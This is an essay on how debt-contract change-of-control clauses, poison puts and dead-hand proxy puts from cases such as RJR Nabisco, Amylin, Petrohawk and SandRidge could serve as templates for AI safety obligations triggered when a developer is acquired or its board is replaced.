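# Change-of-control clauses, poison puts and dead-hand proxy puts as precedents for AI safety commitments

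## Change-of-control clauses in debt contracts and the problem of an AI developer being bought

A change-of-control clause is a contract term that takes effect when ownership of a company, or control of its board, changes hands. Lenders have used such clauses since the 1980s to protect themselves in case a takeover makes a borrower riskier. People who rely on the safety promises of artificial intelligence companies face a similar problem. A developer may promise to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, or to hold back a model that fails. If another company buys the developer, the buyer gains its staff, computers and models, and may drop the promise.

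Buyers now pay tens of billions of dollars for AI companies. SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

The terms of Google's 2014 acquisition of the AI laboratory DeepMind were an early attempt to bind a buyer. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said the following year that they kept its technology out of military and surveillance uses. Google later published its own pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance, then removed it in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The removal does not show what became of the 2014 terms, but it illustrates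 how weak a commitment is when a company can rewrite it alone. Much of today's AI safety regime rests on commitments of this kind. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September 2026 pledges by six companies as part of a self-regulatory framework.

Under a change-of-control clause, the sale itself would bring a duty into force. An acquisition-triggered safety obligation is a binding AI safety duty that starts, tightens or carries a cost when someone acquires the developer. A contract might require the company to fund outside testing for five years after any sale. A buyer who read the contract would know this before signing and could adjust its offer.

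### Bonds, loans and early repayment

A company that borrows from the public issues bonds, also called notes or debentures, which promise interest on fixed dates and repayment of the principal at maturity. A contract called the indenture governs the bonds, and a trustee, usually a bank, administers it for many scattered holders. Holders rarely negotiate the indenture. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York explained in *Metropolitan Life Ins. Co. v. RJR Nabisco, Inc.* (1989) that underwriters ordinarily settle the terms with the company and that investors often buy the bonds afterwards. A holder also can't always enforce the terms alone. Under most of the bonds in that case, a holder could sue only if a quarter of the holders had asked the trustee to act and the trustee had not sued within 60 days.

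A credit agreement is a loan contract with a bank or a group of banks. The lenders are few and the borrower knows who they are, so it can ask them to amend a term or to waive it. The Delaware Court of Chancery, in *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2009), thought restrictive clauses somewhat less worrying in bank loans than in public bonds for this reason. (The Court of Chancery is the trial court that hears disputes over how Delaware companies govern themselves.)

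Both contracts contain covenants, the borrower's promises about its conduct while the debt is outstanding, and both can require early repayment. The repayment price is usually based on par, the face value of the debt. A bond's market price moves above or below par as interest rates and the borrower's prospects change. A put right lets the holder sell the bond back to the company at a stated price, often par. A poison put is a change-of-control clause that gives lenders this right to early repayment.

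How much a poison put strains a company depends on the market price of its bonds. If a company has $500 million of bonds trading at 70 cents on the dollar and a takeover triggers a put at par, the holders can collect $500 million for bonds worth $350 million, and the company must find the whole sum at short notice. If the same bonds were trading at 105 cents, hardly anyone would use the right.

Acceleration has a similar result. The contract lists events of default, such as a missed payment or a broken covenant, and once one occurs the lenders may demand the whole debt at once. Many credit agreements include a change of control among these events. A cross-default clause treats a default under one contract as a default under another. A company with a $100 million bank loan and $400 million of cross-defaulting bonds could therefore face a demand for $500 million because of a change-of-control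 clause in the loan alone.

### How stockholders replace a board

Stockholders own a company and elect its directors, normally at an annual meeting. The directors appoint and supervise the chief executive. Few stockholders attend the meeting, and most sign a proxy, which authorises someone else to cast their votes. Usually the board nominates one candidate for each seat, and those candidates win. A stockholder who wants different directors can nominate rivals and ask the other stockholders for their proxies. This campaign is called a proxy contest.

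If every seat is up for election each year, the challengers can win a majority at a single meeting. Some companies have a staggered board, where only a fraction of the directors stand each year, so winning a majority takes two meetings.

Delaware judges protect this vote with some care. In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court repeated an earlier case's observation that stockholders generally have only two protections against poor business performance: they can sell their shares or vote the directors out. A debt contract that makes the company owe a large payment if stockholders vote the directors out weakens the second protection. It may also weaken the first if it drives away bidders who would have paid more for the shares.

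### RJR Nabisco and the bondholders who had no clause

In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, and the company then owes the debt. The best-known example began on October 20, 1988, when F. Ross Johnson, chief executive of the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, proposed a $17 billion buyout at $75 a share. A bidding war followed, and on December 1 a committee of directors recommended an offer from the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) of $24 billion, or roughly $109 a share.

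KKR supplied very little of the money for its buyout of RJR Nabisco. The Los Angeles Times article *KKR Will Get $234.4 Million if Buyout Falls Through* listed $2.7 billion from four lead banks, $11.3 billion that those banks hoped to raise from other banks, $6 billion of junk bonds (high-interest bonds from a risky borrower) and $2 billion that KKR had raised from pension funds, insurers and other institutions. RJR Nabisco was to take on roughly $19 billion of new debt.

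The stockholders collected the higher price, but RJR Nabisco's existing bondholders got nothing extra. They were still earning interest rates that suited a safe borrower, though the company no longer was one. Metropolitan Life, an insurer with about $340 million of the bonds, sued together with a smaller insurer. Metropolitan Life alleged that the takeover fight had cost it $40 million in market value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Nabisco Settles Suit With Met Life Over Buyout*.

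RJR Nabisco had not broken any written term. It was still paying interest, and a typical indenture expressly allowed it to merge as long as the successor was a United States corporation and assumed the debt. The insurers therefore relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which under New York law bars each side from depriving the other of what it bargained for. They argued that they had bargained for investment-grade bonds and that the buyout had destroyed that status.

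The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York disagreed. It found that the indentures gave the bondholders regular interest and the eventual return of principal. An implied duty could protect those benefits, but it could not add a limit on new debt that the insurers had never obtained.

Metropolitan Life's own files weakened its position. After an earlier buyout cut one rating on bonds it held from BBB to B, a 1982 memorandum proposed closing the "loophole" with a covenant on changes in ownership. The memorandum also predicted that large public companies would resist, because forced repayment would make an acquisition more expensive and could lower the price a bidder offered stockholders. A 1985 memorandum added that demanding takeover protection would effectively shut the insurer out of the market for public industrial bonds. Two of Metropolitan Life's holdings had once included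 limits on new debt, but the insurer gave up those limits in exchange for a parent company's guarantee and other benefits.

The insurers also pointed to speeches by RJR Nabisco executives and to a former treasurer's sworn view that the company had made commitments to its bondholders. The court held that none of this could add a term to the indentures, because under the parol evidence rule outside statements cannot supplement a contract whose written terms are clear. The same rule would probably bar a developer's published principles or its chief executive's speeches if someone offered them to fill a gap in a written agreement. But the decision came from a federal trial court applying New York law to standard-form bonds held by expert investors, and the judge left open whether other parties might succeed in other circumstances. Metropolitan Life and RJR Nabisco settled in 1991.

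### The clauses spread, and directors benefit too

Lenders who wanted protection had to write it into the contract. BLB&G's *Proxy Puts* (2009), an article by a law firm that represents stockholders against such clauses, traces poison puts to the 1980s. According to the article, the early ones made debt payable at par when a company agreed to a takeover or carried out certain restructurings, and clauses tied to board membership came later. In 2014 a lawyer for the bank SunTrust told the Court of Chancery that every bond indenture contained a change-of-control provision. The lawyer was arguing for a client and surely overstated the point, but the judge did not dispute it.

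Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster offered an explanation for the spread of these clauses in *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. John W. Ballantine, et al* (2014), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about a loan to the company Healthways. He said that lenders and directors both gain because the clauses make incumbent directors harder to remove: "It's a win-win for them." The stockholder loses, because he takes no part in negotiating the loan and must pay for a lawsuit to object. Laster made the remark during argument and not in his ruling, so it has no force as precedent.

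Laster's point is compatible with the 1982 memorandum's prediction that managers would resist. The same clause may lower the bid stockholders receive, as the memorandum described, and help directors keep their seats by deterring a bidder or challenger, as Laster described. A safety obligation that discourages buyers would invite the same suspicion, because it would also help the people who agreed to it stay in office.

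### Three triggers

Suppose a company has twelve directors and its stockholders elect seven new ones after a proxy contest. The contract's definition of a change of control determines whether the lenders can now demand repayment.

A clause triggered by an acquisition or merger does not take effect here, because no buyer has taken over the company or its business and the same stockholders own it as before.

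A proxy put treats a new board majority as a change of control unless the old board approved the new directors. The 2007 indenture of the drug company Amylin, described in a 2009 Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, worked this way. Noteholders could demand repayment at face value if "Continuing Directors" ceased to be a majority of the board. These were the directors in office when the company issued the notes, plus anyone whose election or nomination a majority of the continuing directors then in office had approved.

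Under a dead-hand proxy put, the old board cannot prevent a default by approving the new directors. Amylin's credit agreement measured board turnover over any period of 24 months. A new director did not count as a continuing director if their first nomination resulted from an actual or threatened proxy contest, unless the board itself was soliciting the votes. If a default occurred, only the lenders could waive it.

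The leading Delaware rulings (Amylin, SandRidge in 2013 and Healthways in 2014) all arose from clauses about board majorities, so they apply only indirectly to a duty that begins when a buyer acquires an AI developer. Board elections and acquisitions can overlap, because a hostile bidder often runs a proxy contest alongside a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from stockholders. A carelessly worded acquisition trigger might therefore also be set off by a board election.

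### The standards of review

Delaware courts examine some board decisions more rigorously than others. The degree of scrutiny, called the standard of review, often decides the case.

Under the business judgment rule, the deferential standard, a court leaves a board's decision alone if the decision has any rational business purpose and the directors acted in good faith and without a personal stake. Directors who failed to inform themselves properly lose this protection only if they were grossly negligent.

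Courts apply Unocal review, named after a 1985 takeover case, to a board's defensive measures. The directors must show that they had reasonable grounds for believing the company faced a danger and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. A measure fails if it coerces stockholders, takes away their choice or otherwise falls outside the range of reasonable responses.

The Blasius standard, from a 1988 case, protects the election of directors. A board that acts for the primary purpose of impeding the stockholders' vote must show a compelling justification, even if it honestly believed it was helping the company. In Coster, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that judges had in practice made this test part of Unocal review, paying particular attention to the board's motives and to whether stockholders can still vote freely.

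## Defining the event that triggers the obligation

A change-of-control definition usually lists several alternative events, which lawyers call limbs, and any one of them triggers the clause. A safety obligation could use the same structure. But lenders wrote these definitions to protect repayment, so some of the wording makes little sense when the concern is that a buyer will stop testing AI models.

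### The limbs of a recent definition

CoreWeave, which rents data-centre computing power to AI companies, issued convertible notes in December 2025. Holders can exchange the notes for company shares, and CoreWeave's *Indenture* (2025) also lets them require the company to buy the notes back after a "Fundamental Change", the contract's term for a change of control.

The first limb is met when a person or group acquires stock with "more than 50% of the voting power" and discloses this in a filing under the federal securities laws. The filing requirement works for CoreWeave because its shares trade on Nasdaq. Many AI developers are private, and if the buyer is private too, there may never be such a filing. The limb also counts only Class A shares, although CoreWeave has two other classes. A developer whose founders hold special voting shares would need a clause that counts every class.

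The second limb covers "any share exchange, consolidation or merger" that turns the common stock into cash, securities or other property. It excludes deals in which the existing stockholders keep more than half the votes, in roughly the same proportions as before. A company can therefore put a new holding company on top of itself without owing anyone repayment.

The next trigger is a "sale, lease or other transfer" of "all or substantially all" of the company's assets, in one transaction or several, to anyone except its own wholly owned subsidiaries. No fixed percentage defines "substantially all". Courts consider how much of the company's value was transferred and whether the rest can carry on the business, and Delaware judges have taken the phrase to mean nearly everything. This trigger fits an AI developer badly because the developer's main asset may be its model weights, the numbers that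 make up a trained model, and it can give a buyer a copy while keeping the original.

The liquidation limb takes effect when stockholders approve a plan to wind up the company, before it sells any assets. That timing would suit a safety obligation, since the holder could act before the company sold its models to the highest bidder. The final limb covers the delisting of CoreWeave's shares from the main stock exchanges. It protects noteholders who hope to convert their notes into shares they can sell, so a safety agreement can leave it out. CoreWeave's definition has no limb about a new board majority, the kind of clause at issue in Amylin.

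The largest AI companies often borrow without a change-of-control clause. Jenkins (2026), in *Debt Offerings*, quoted an analyst who had found none in recent bonds from Alphabet, Oracle and Meta. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) attaches the indenture for $25 billion of notes, and its list of covenants includes a limit on secured debt but nothing on a change of control. SpaceX pays 5.35% to 6.65% on those notes. CoreWeave agreed to pay 9.625% on dollar notes it priced the same month, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on CoreWeave’s Pricing of US$1.25 Billion of Senior Notes* (2026). Borrowers that lenders compete to serve can refuse these clauses, and a leading AI developer could probably refuse a safety trigger too, unless the other side had something the developer needed.

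### Double triggers

Many bond contracts require a second event, in addition to a change of control, before holders can demand repayment. Lawyers call this a double trigger, and the second event is usually a poor credit rating. Agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the safer grades are called investment grade. If a strong buyer takes over and the bonds remain investment grade, the company does not have to repay them early.

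The rating test comes in two forms. In one, an agency must cut the rating below investment grade during a set window, for example from 60 days before the deal becomes public until 60 days after it closes. In the other, holders can demand repayment unless the bonds have at least a stated rating on a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after closing. The second form is harder on a weak borrower. If its bonds were already below the required rating, holders can demand repayment without a downgrade unless the buyer gets the rating raised by that date.

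A contract can also use a rating test to permit a particular deal in advance. Tesla signed $30 billion of credit agreements on September 29, 2026. *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that these agreements permit a merger with a company that Elon Musk controls if two investment-grade ratings hold for 90 days. This provision may soon matter in practice. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reported that SpaceX has formed a board committee to evaluate a combination with Tesla.

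For a safety obligation, the second event could be a lapse in testing. Under the first form, the duty would begin if someone bought the developer and, within two years of the purchase, the developer released a more capable model without outside tests. Under the second, the duty would begin 60 days after the purchase closed unless an outside assessor confirmed that testing had continued at its earlier standard.

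The second version seems better because it makes the buyer, who has the evidence, produce it. Under the first, the holder has to discover the lapse and prove it, and by then the public may already be using the model.

Either version needs a trustworthy assessor. Bond lawyers can refer to S&P and Moody's, which already grade thousands of borrowers on published scales. No AI safety assessor has that standing, so the contract would have to name one, specify what it must check and provide for a replacement if it closes or resigns. If the developer alone could choose the assessor, it would in effect control the second trigger.

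### How courts read the wording

In *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Lamb (2009) repeated the rule that indentures "are to be read strictly". A company may do anything lawful that its indenture does not expressly restrict. The insurers lost the RJR Nabisco case for much the same reason.

In *Law Debenture Trust Company of New York v. Petrohawk Energy Corp* (2007), Vice Chancellor Strine decided a case that depended on a fraction of one percent of the voting shares in a merged company. KCS Energy had issued $275 million of notes in 2004, which holders could sell back at 101% of face value after a change of control. In April 2006 KCS agreed to merge into Petrohawk Energy, with cash and Petrohawk shares going to KCS stockholders. The merger would be a change of control unless they ended up with a majority of the voting shares in the combined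 company.

Based on the share counts at signing, the former KCS stockholders would have had 49.88% after the merger. KCS's chief executive told investors the next day that the merger would trigger the clause. The companies avoided triggering it by having Petrohawk redeem (buy back and cancel) 590,271 preferred shares before the merger closed. Those shares would otherwise have counted. The former KCS stockholders then had 50.06%, about 92,500 shares more than half.

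The noteholders argued that the preferred shares should still count. They said Petrohawk had decided to redeem the shares too late to give the preferred stockholders the 30 days' notice they were due, or to comply with a federal rule on tender offers. Petrohawk answered that the shares no longer existed, and the noteholders admitted this.

Strine ruled for Petrohawk without a trial. He saw no evidence that the redemption was defective. He also thought a defect would not matter, because the notice rules protected the preferred stockholders and the noteholders had no right to enforce them. A company does not break its contract by arranging a deal to avoid a repurchase clause. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2008.

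The merger was a change of control under several KCS executives' employment contracts, though not under the indenture. The contracts entitled the executives to payments unless the former KCS stockholders kept 51% of the combined company, and the executives collected about $15 million.

Strict reading has limits, and in Petrohawk Strine rejected the noteholders' most literal argument. The indenture defined "the Company" as KCS and did not mention successors. The noteholders argued that KCS had ceased to exist, so nobody on the combined company's board could count as an approved director of "the Company". Strine said this reading would make every merger in which KCS disappeared a change of control, although another section of the indenture expressly allowed such mergers. He also said that a merged company takes over its predecessor's contracts unless they clearly provide otherwise. That default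 helps the holder of a safety promise, because a developer can't escape the promise merely by merging into its buyer.

Petrohawk, like the RJR Nabisco decision, concerned fairly standard bond terms. A judge would have more room to consider the parties' intent if a negotiated safety agreement were ambiguous. The threshold in Petrohawk was not ambiguous, however, and 50.06% is a majority in any contract.

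A later case had the opposite outcome because the lenders had chosen a broader term. Foresight Energy, a coal company, had $600 million of notes. According to Quimbee's *Wilmington Savings Fund Society v. Foresight Energy L.L.C*, a change of control occurred if anyone but the founder became the "beneficial owner" of more than 35% of the votes in the entity that ran the business. Murray Energy agreed to buy 34%. The indenture used the federal securities law definition of beneficial ownership, as Mondaq's *Indentures Meet the Securities Laws* explains, and that definition includes votes a person can influence by agreement as well as votes they own. Laster (2015) therefore held that a change of control had occurred, even though the stake Murray agreed to buy was below 35%.

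### AI deals measured against the definition

Applying CoreWeave's definition to the deals of the AI companies below is a useful test for anyone thinking of copying it, although, as far as is publicly known, those companies did not agree to it themselves.

In three of the best-known deals, one company licensed another's technology and hired its leaders without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, including its chief executive. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and some researchers of Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, and reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a licence to its technology. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder and other leaders, reportedly for $20 billion.

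None of the three deals meets the vote-purchase limb, because the buyer didn't acquire a majority of the shares. Nor do they meet the merger and liquidation limbs, because Inflection, Windsurf and Groq all continued as separate companies. Only the asset limb is arguable. A holder could say that a licence is an "other transfer" and that the licence and the hiring together form one series of transactions, but would probably lose. The licences were non-exclusive, so each company still owned its technology and could license it to others. Employees aren't assets that a company can sell, and they are free to resign.

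Groq would give the holder the best chance. Nvidia's reported price was almost three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the whole company three months earlier, which suggests that Nvidia got most of what was valuable. Inflection is a harder case, since Microsoft paid about a sixth of Inflection's last valuation of $4 billion. Britain's competition regulator still treated that deal as a merger it could review, because the team and its know-how had moved to Microsoft, though it later cleared the deal. But the regulator was applying a statute with a broad concept of a merger, while a private holder can rely only on the words of the contract.

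Within days of the Google deal, another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf. That purchase would have met the vote limb and triggered the safety duty, but only after the chief executive and some of the researchers had gone to Google, which would not have been bound by it.

Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, also fell just short of a change of control, but for a different reason. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Scale's chief executive. The stake reportedly carried no votes, so lowering the threshold from 50% to 35%, as in Foresight, would not have been enough. The clause would also have to count the buyer's share of the company's value, whether or not that share carried votes.

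When SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, it kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that this structure avoided the repayment of billions of dollars of debt (Reuters, *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*, 2026). According to a summary of the report on the site Gondola, repayment was avoided because the deal did not trigger change-of-control clauses.

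CoreWeave's wording would probably have covered xAI's merger with SpaceX. xAI's stockholders exchanged their shares for SpaceX shares, as the merger part of the definition describes. The exception for continuing stockholders comes close to applying, because Musk held large stakes in both companies and the old xAI stockholders, including him, may well have kept most of the votes. But the exception also requires them to hold those votes in "substantially the same proportions" as before, which is unlikely after a merger with a company about four times as valuable.

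Many junk-bond definitions would have produced the opposite result. They exclude "permitted holders", usually the founder and early investors, so moving a company from one of Musk's businesses to another would not count as a change of control. The terms of xAI's loans are private, but such an exclusion is one possible explanation for what Reuters' sources described. In any case, a month later X and xAI were preparing to repay about $17.5 billion of debt in full, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026).

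An acquirer that keeps its target as a subsidiary could also avoid the target's safety obligation by moving staff or models out of it. Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* quotes a partner explaining that a target's earlier liabilities do not necessarily become the parent's. If xAI had promised outside testing, xAI would still owe it, but SpaceX could move researchers or models into its own business, where the promise did not apply. The asset-transfer part of CoreWeave's definition would cover a transfer of nearly everything to the parent, but not a transfer of half.

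SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which closed in August 2026, would probably not have counted as a change of control under CoreWeave's definition, even though SpaceX bought the whole company and so met the vote limb. An exception at the end of the definition excludes a takeover if at least 90% of the payment consists of shares listed on a major exchange and the notes become convertible into those shares. SpaceX agreed to pay entirely in stock (Law360's *SpaceX Inks $60B Cursor Deal As Gibson Dunn, Kirkland Lead*), and by late June its shares were trading on Nasdaq. The exception is sensible for convertible noteholders, who end up with a claim on shares they can easily sell. A safety agreement that copied it would exempt a $60 billion takeover for a reason unrelated to safety.

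### Choosing how wide to draw the trigger

A drafter could respond to these near misses by widening every limb, but each extension also covers some ordinary business.

Lowering the ownership threshold is the simplest change. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion sells $6 billion of new shares to one investor. The investor then owns 37.5% of a company worth $16 billion, which counts as a change of control if the threshold is 35% but not if it is 50%. AI developers need sums like this to buy computers, and Bloomberg reported that xAI raised $20 billion of new equity in January 2026. With a low threshold, the developer might have to ask the holder for a waiver each time it raised money, and the holder could demand something unrelated to safety in return. Investors might pay less for the shares because of this risk.

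A new limb of the definition could cover deals like those involving Inflection, Windsurf and Groq. It might apply when one company and its affiliates hold a licence to the developer's core technology and, within any twelve months, hire the developer's chief executive or more than a third of its research staff. All three deals would meet that test, but the Scale AI deal would meet it only if the limb treated buying a stake worth a quarter of the developer as equivalent to a licence.

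The limb would sometimes apply when nobody had planned a takeover. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's models, announced that it would hire him. He returned to OpenAI within days, but if he had started work at Microsoft, the limb would have applied because of the board's own decision to dismiss him. A drafter could make the limb apply only if both the chief executive and a third of the researchers leave, but a buyer could then avoid it by hiring the researchers without the chief executive.

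The licensee in such a deal has not signed the contract, so a trigger alone would bind only the developer, which would have just lost the people able to comply. The developer would need to promise in advance not to grant this kind of licence unless the licensee also accepted the safety duty.

Petrohawk suggests a simpler fix. The companies in that case avoided the trigger by changing the share count between signing and closing. A clause that measured ownership at both dates and used the lower figure would have required only arithmetic. It would have produced 49.88%, and the noteholders would have won. A drafter could also include any transaction whose purpose is to avoid the trigger. That would cover schemes nobody has thought of yet, but the parties would have to argue about motives, and a buyer could not be sure before signing whether the duty applied.

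The exclusions need as much attention as the events the definition covers. An exclusion for internal reorganisations is worth keeping, provided the new parent company accepts the same duty. The listed-share exception should be removed. An exclusion for permitted holders is harder to judge. It stops founders from triggering the obligation needlessly when they move shares between their own companies, but a founder can also be the person who wants to end the testing.

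A double trigger makes a broad definition easier to accept. The developer in the earlier example could sell a 37.5% stake without taking on new obligations if the outside assessor confirmed that its testing had continued. A company that had just lost most of its researchers to a licensee would find it much harder to get that confirmation.

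## Triggers tied to a new board majority: Amylin and SandRidge

A safety agreement could also take effect when stockholders replace most of the board. A drafter would include this trigger because new directors can end a testing programme as easily as a new owner can. Many loans and bonds contain this kind of trigger, and two Delaware Court of Chancery decisions show the problems it causes. In each case, stockholders wanted new directors, and the company had warned them that electing a new majority could make a very large debt repayable.

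### Amylin's debts and the two funds

Amylin Pharmaceuticals developed drugs for diabetes and obesity. In January 2009 two investment funds told the company, a day apart, that they would each nominate five candidates for its twelve-seat board. Icahn Partners owned about 8.8% of the shares, and Eastbourne Capital Management owned 12.5%. Electing six of the ten candidates would have triggered the company's proxy puts, because the six remaining directors would no longer have been a majority.

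Amylin owed $575 million on notes it had issued in 2007 and $125 million on a bank loan. It could also draw $15 million on a credit line from the same lenders, and a cross-default clause covered $200 million of older notes. If everything came due at once, Amylin would have to repay up to $915 million. At the end of 2008 it had about $817 million in cash and short-term investments, which was about $98 million too little.

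The noteholders had a strong incentive to demand repayment. The 2007 notes were trading at about 55 cents on the dollar, according to a later ruling on legal fees, *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Bradbury* (Noble, 2010), so holders could have collected $575 million for notes worth roughly $316 million.

A pension fund for San Antonio's police officers and firefighters, which owned Amylin stock, sued in March 2009. It asked the court to declare the clauses unenforceable and accused the directors of carelessness in agreeing to them. One of its lawyers was J. Travis Laster, later the judge in the Healthways case. Amylin soon sided with the pension fund on the main question. The company believed its board could avoid the put in the indenture by approving the funds' candidates, and it had asked the trustee for the noteholders to confirm this, but the trustee refused.

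### Approving candidates without endorsing them

The dispute was over what "approved" meant in the indenture's definition of a continuing director. The trustee argued that approving someone means endorsing or recommending them, so a board that was urging stockholders to vote against the funds' candidates could not approve them. Amylin cited a legal dictionary that defines approval as giving formal sanction. Under that definition, a board could approve the candidates for the purposes of the indenture and still campaign against them.

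Lamb agreed with Amylin, largely because of how the indenture compared with the credit agreement for the company's bank loan. The credit agreement had a dead-hand exclusion, which made it seem stricter, but its lookback period was only 24 months, so a new director who served that long would count as an original member. The indenture had no such limit, so a director whom the board did not approve would remain unapproved until the notes matured in 2014.

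The trustee's reading would therefore have made the indenture the harsher of the two contracts. If stockholders had elected two challengers a year for three years, no single election would have changed control of the board, but the third would have allowed noteholders to demand $575 million.

The loan negotiations supported the same conclusion. Amylin's lawyers had asked Bank of America, which acted for the lenders, to use the indenture's definition in the credit agreement, but the bank insisted on its own standard form. Lamb inferred that the bank, an outsider to the indenture, had read the indenture's clause as the less restrictive of the two.

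The duty of good faith implied in every contract limits the board's power to approve rival candidates. The board may approve them if it honestly concludes that electing them would not be materially adverse to the company or its stockholders. This rule came from Hills Stores v. Bozic, an earlier case about executives' severance pay. In a footnote, Lamb added that directors need not consider the noteholders' interests in making this judgment.

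He did not decide whether Amylin's board had met the standard. He had no minutes or other record of its deliberations. The board's campaign letters accused the funds of not understanding the business, but he discounted this as election puffery. The timing of the board's promise to approve the candidates was more troubling. It came in a partial settlement in which the pension fund withdrew its allegations of disloyalty and agreed not to seek damages, so the directors might have been protecting themselves.

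By then the question was no longer urgent, because after the trial Eastbourne had cut its list to three candidates and Icahn had cut its list to two. At least seven continuing directors would therefore remain however the stockholders voted.

The holding in Amylin therefore concerns the meaning of one word in one indenture, under which the board could approve candidates it opposed. The opinion's best-known passage discusses a stricter clause, one that would prevent a board from ever approving the winners of a contested election. On Lamb's reading, the indenture contained no such clause. If one did, he wrote, the court would want evidence about why the directors had agreed to it. At a minimum, they must have believed in good faith that they were getting "extraordinarily valuable economic benefits" that the company could not otherwise obtain. The court would also have to consider whether the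 clause was unenforceable because it offended public policy.

These remarks are dicta, meaning that the judge did not need them to decide the case. Later judges may follow them but don't have to. They still matter to anyone who hopes to enforce such a clause. In another footnote, the court warned that a term so hostile to stockholders' voting rights would probably put the trustee and noteholders on notice that a court might refuse to enforce it. A safety organisation that accepted a similar term would probably be treated as having had the same notice.

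### Directors who did not know about the clause

Several facts supported the pension fund's claim of carelessness. The underwriters' lawyers put the continuing-director clause in their first draft of the terms, and Amylin's lawyers did not change it. Nobody mentioned it to the committee of directors that approved the notes. Amylin's chief executive and chief financial officer admitted first learning of it in February 2009, about 20 months after the company issued the notes.

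The claim failed because the fund had to show gross negligence, and the committee had hired well-qualified lawyers and taken advice from managers and bankers. The committee had also asked its lawyers whether the notes contained any "unusual or not customary" terms, and they had said no. Lamb did not think directors had to study every word of a 98-page indenture. But he was plainly uneasy about the result, and he said company lawyers should tell the board about any term that might restrict the stockholders' vote, even a customary one.

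The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed Lamb's decision in a short order in October 2009. It adopted his reasons and added, as something it considered implicit in them, that the pension fund had not shown that approving the put in 2007 involved any "reasonably foreseeable material risk" to the company or its stockholders. The risk appeared only months later, and the financial crisis then made it worse.

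This point protects directors because it judges them by what they could foresee when they signed. It protects today's directors less than it did Amylin's, because a published opinion has since described the danger of proxy puts in detail. The directors of an AI developer that was already talking to possible buyers could hardly call an acquisition unforeseeable.

### The lenders' waiver

The pension fund had also challenged the stricter clause in the credit agreement, but the court never ruled on it. Three days before the trial, Amylin and Bank of America agreed on a waiver covering the 2009 election, and enough of the other lenders soon consented.

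The fee for the waiver was modest. If the election triggered the clause, Amylin would pay the lenders 50 basis points (0.5%) of whatever it owed them, or $625,000 on the $125 million loan. Bank of America would receive a further 25 basis points for seeking the other lenders' consent. The waiver was also conditional on Amylin producing a final judgment, a court-approved settlement or an opinion from the trustee's lawyers establishing that the election would not let the noteholders demand repayment. Presumably the banks did not want the noteholders to be repaid before they were.

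Stockholders elected only two of the five challengers, which did not trigger the clause. Shortly before the Supreme Court heard the appeal, the lenders waived the clause for the rest of the loan at no charge. In November 2009 the board approved the two new directors for the purposes of the indenture. Noble treated the waiver and the approval as real benefits of the lawsuit and awarded the pension fund's lawyers $2.9 million. The lawyers had asked for about twice that, and Amylin had argued that they deserved nothing.

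The banks waived the clause for free, which suggests that it was worth little to them, though they may also have wanted to avoid the risk of losing on appeal. Amylin had not tried to get an amendment from its scattered noteholders, which Lamb thought understandable. An AI developer would likewise find it easier to bargain with one named holder of a safety promise than with a large class of beneficiaries.

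### SandRidge's $4.3 billion warning

SandRidge Energy, an oil and gas company in Oklahoma City, went public at $26 a share in 2007. The price reached about $68 the following summer but had fallen below $6 by March 2013. TPG-Axon, a hedge fund with about 7% of the stock, blamed the board and complained that Tom Ward, the chief executive, had received more than $150 million over five years while the company did badly.

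TPG-Axon wanted to replace all seven directors without waiting for an annual meeting. Delaware law generally allows stockholders to act by written consent if the holders of enough shares sign within 60 days. The fund began collecting consents, and the board asked stockholders to revoke any they had signed.

The board's main filing against the fund, SandRidge Energy's *Consent Revocation Statement* (2013), reproduces the clauses at issue. SandRidge had $4.3 billion of notes in six series. If a majority of the board changed within any two-year period, the company had to offer to buy all the notes at 101% of face value, or about $4.34 billion. A new director did not count towards the change if their election or nomination was approved by two-thirds of the directors still in office who were original members or had already been approved themselves. On a seven-member board, approval took five votes,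 so any three directors could block it.

In the filing, SandRidge told stockholders that refinancing the notes would be an "extreme, risky and unnecessary financial burden". It acknowledged that the board could prevent the need to refinance by approving TPG-Axon's candidates, but said the board had not yet decided whether to do so.

Gerald Kallick, a stockholder who supported TPG-Axon, had sued on January 7, arguing that the directors were breaching their duties by not approving the candidates. On February 7 the court scheduled a hearing on his request for an injunction, and the next day the board reversed its position. It announced that the notes were trading above 101% of face value, so holders were unlikely to sell them back, and that the company could borrow whatever it needed to pay those who did. It then asked the court to cancel the hearing, arguing that no serious harm was likely.

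The market had not changed. Strine (2013) pointed out in *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy, Inc* that the notes had been trading well above 101% since the previous September, including on the days when the board called a refinancing extreme and risky. Strine, by then Chancellor (the head of the court), kept the hearing on the calendar.

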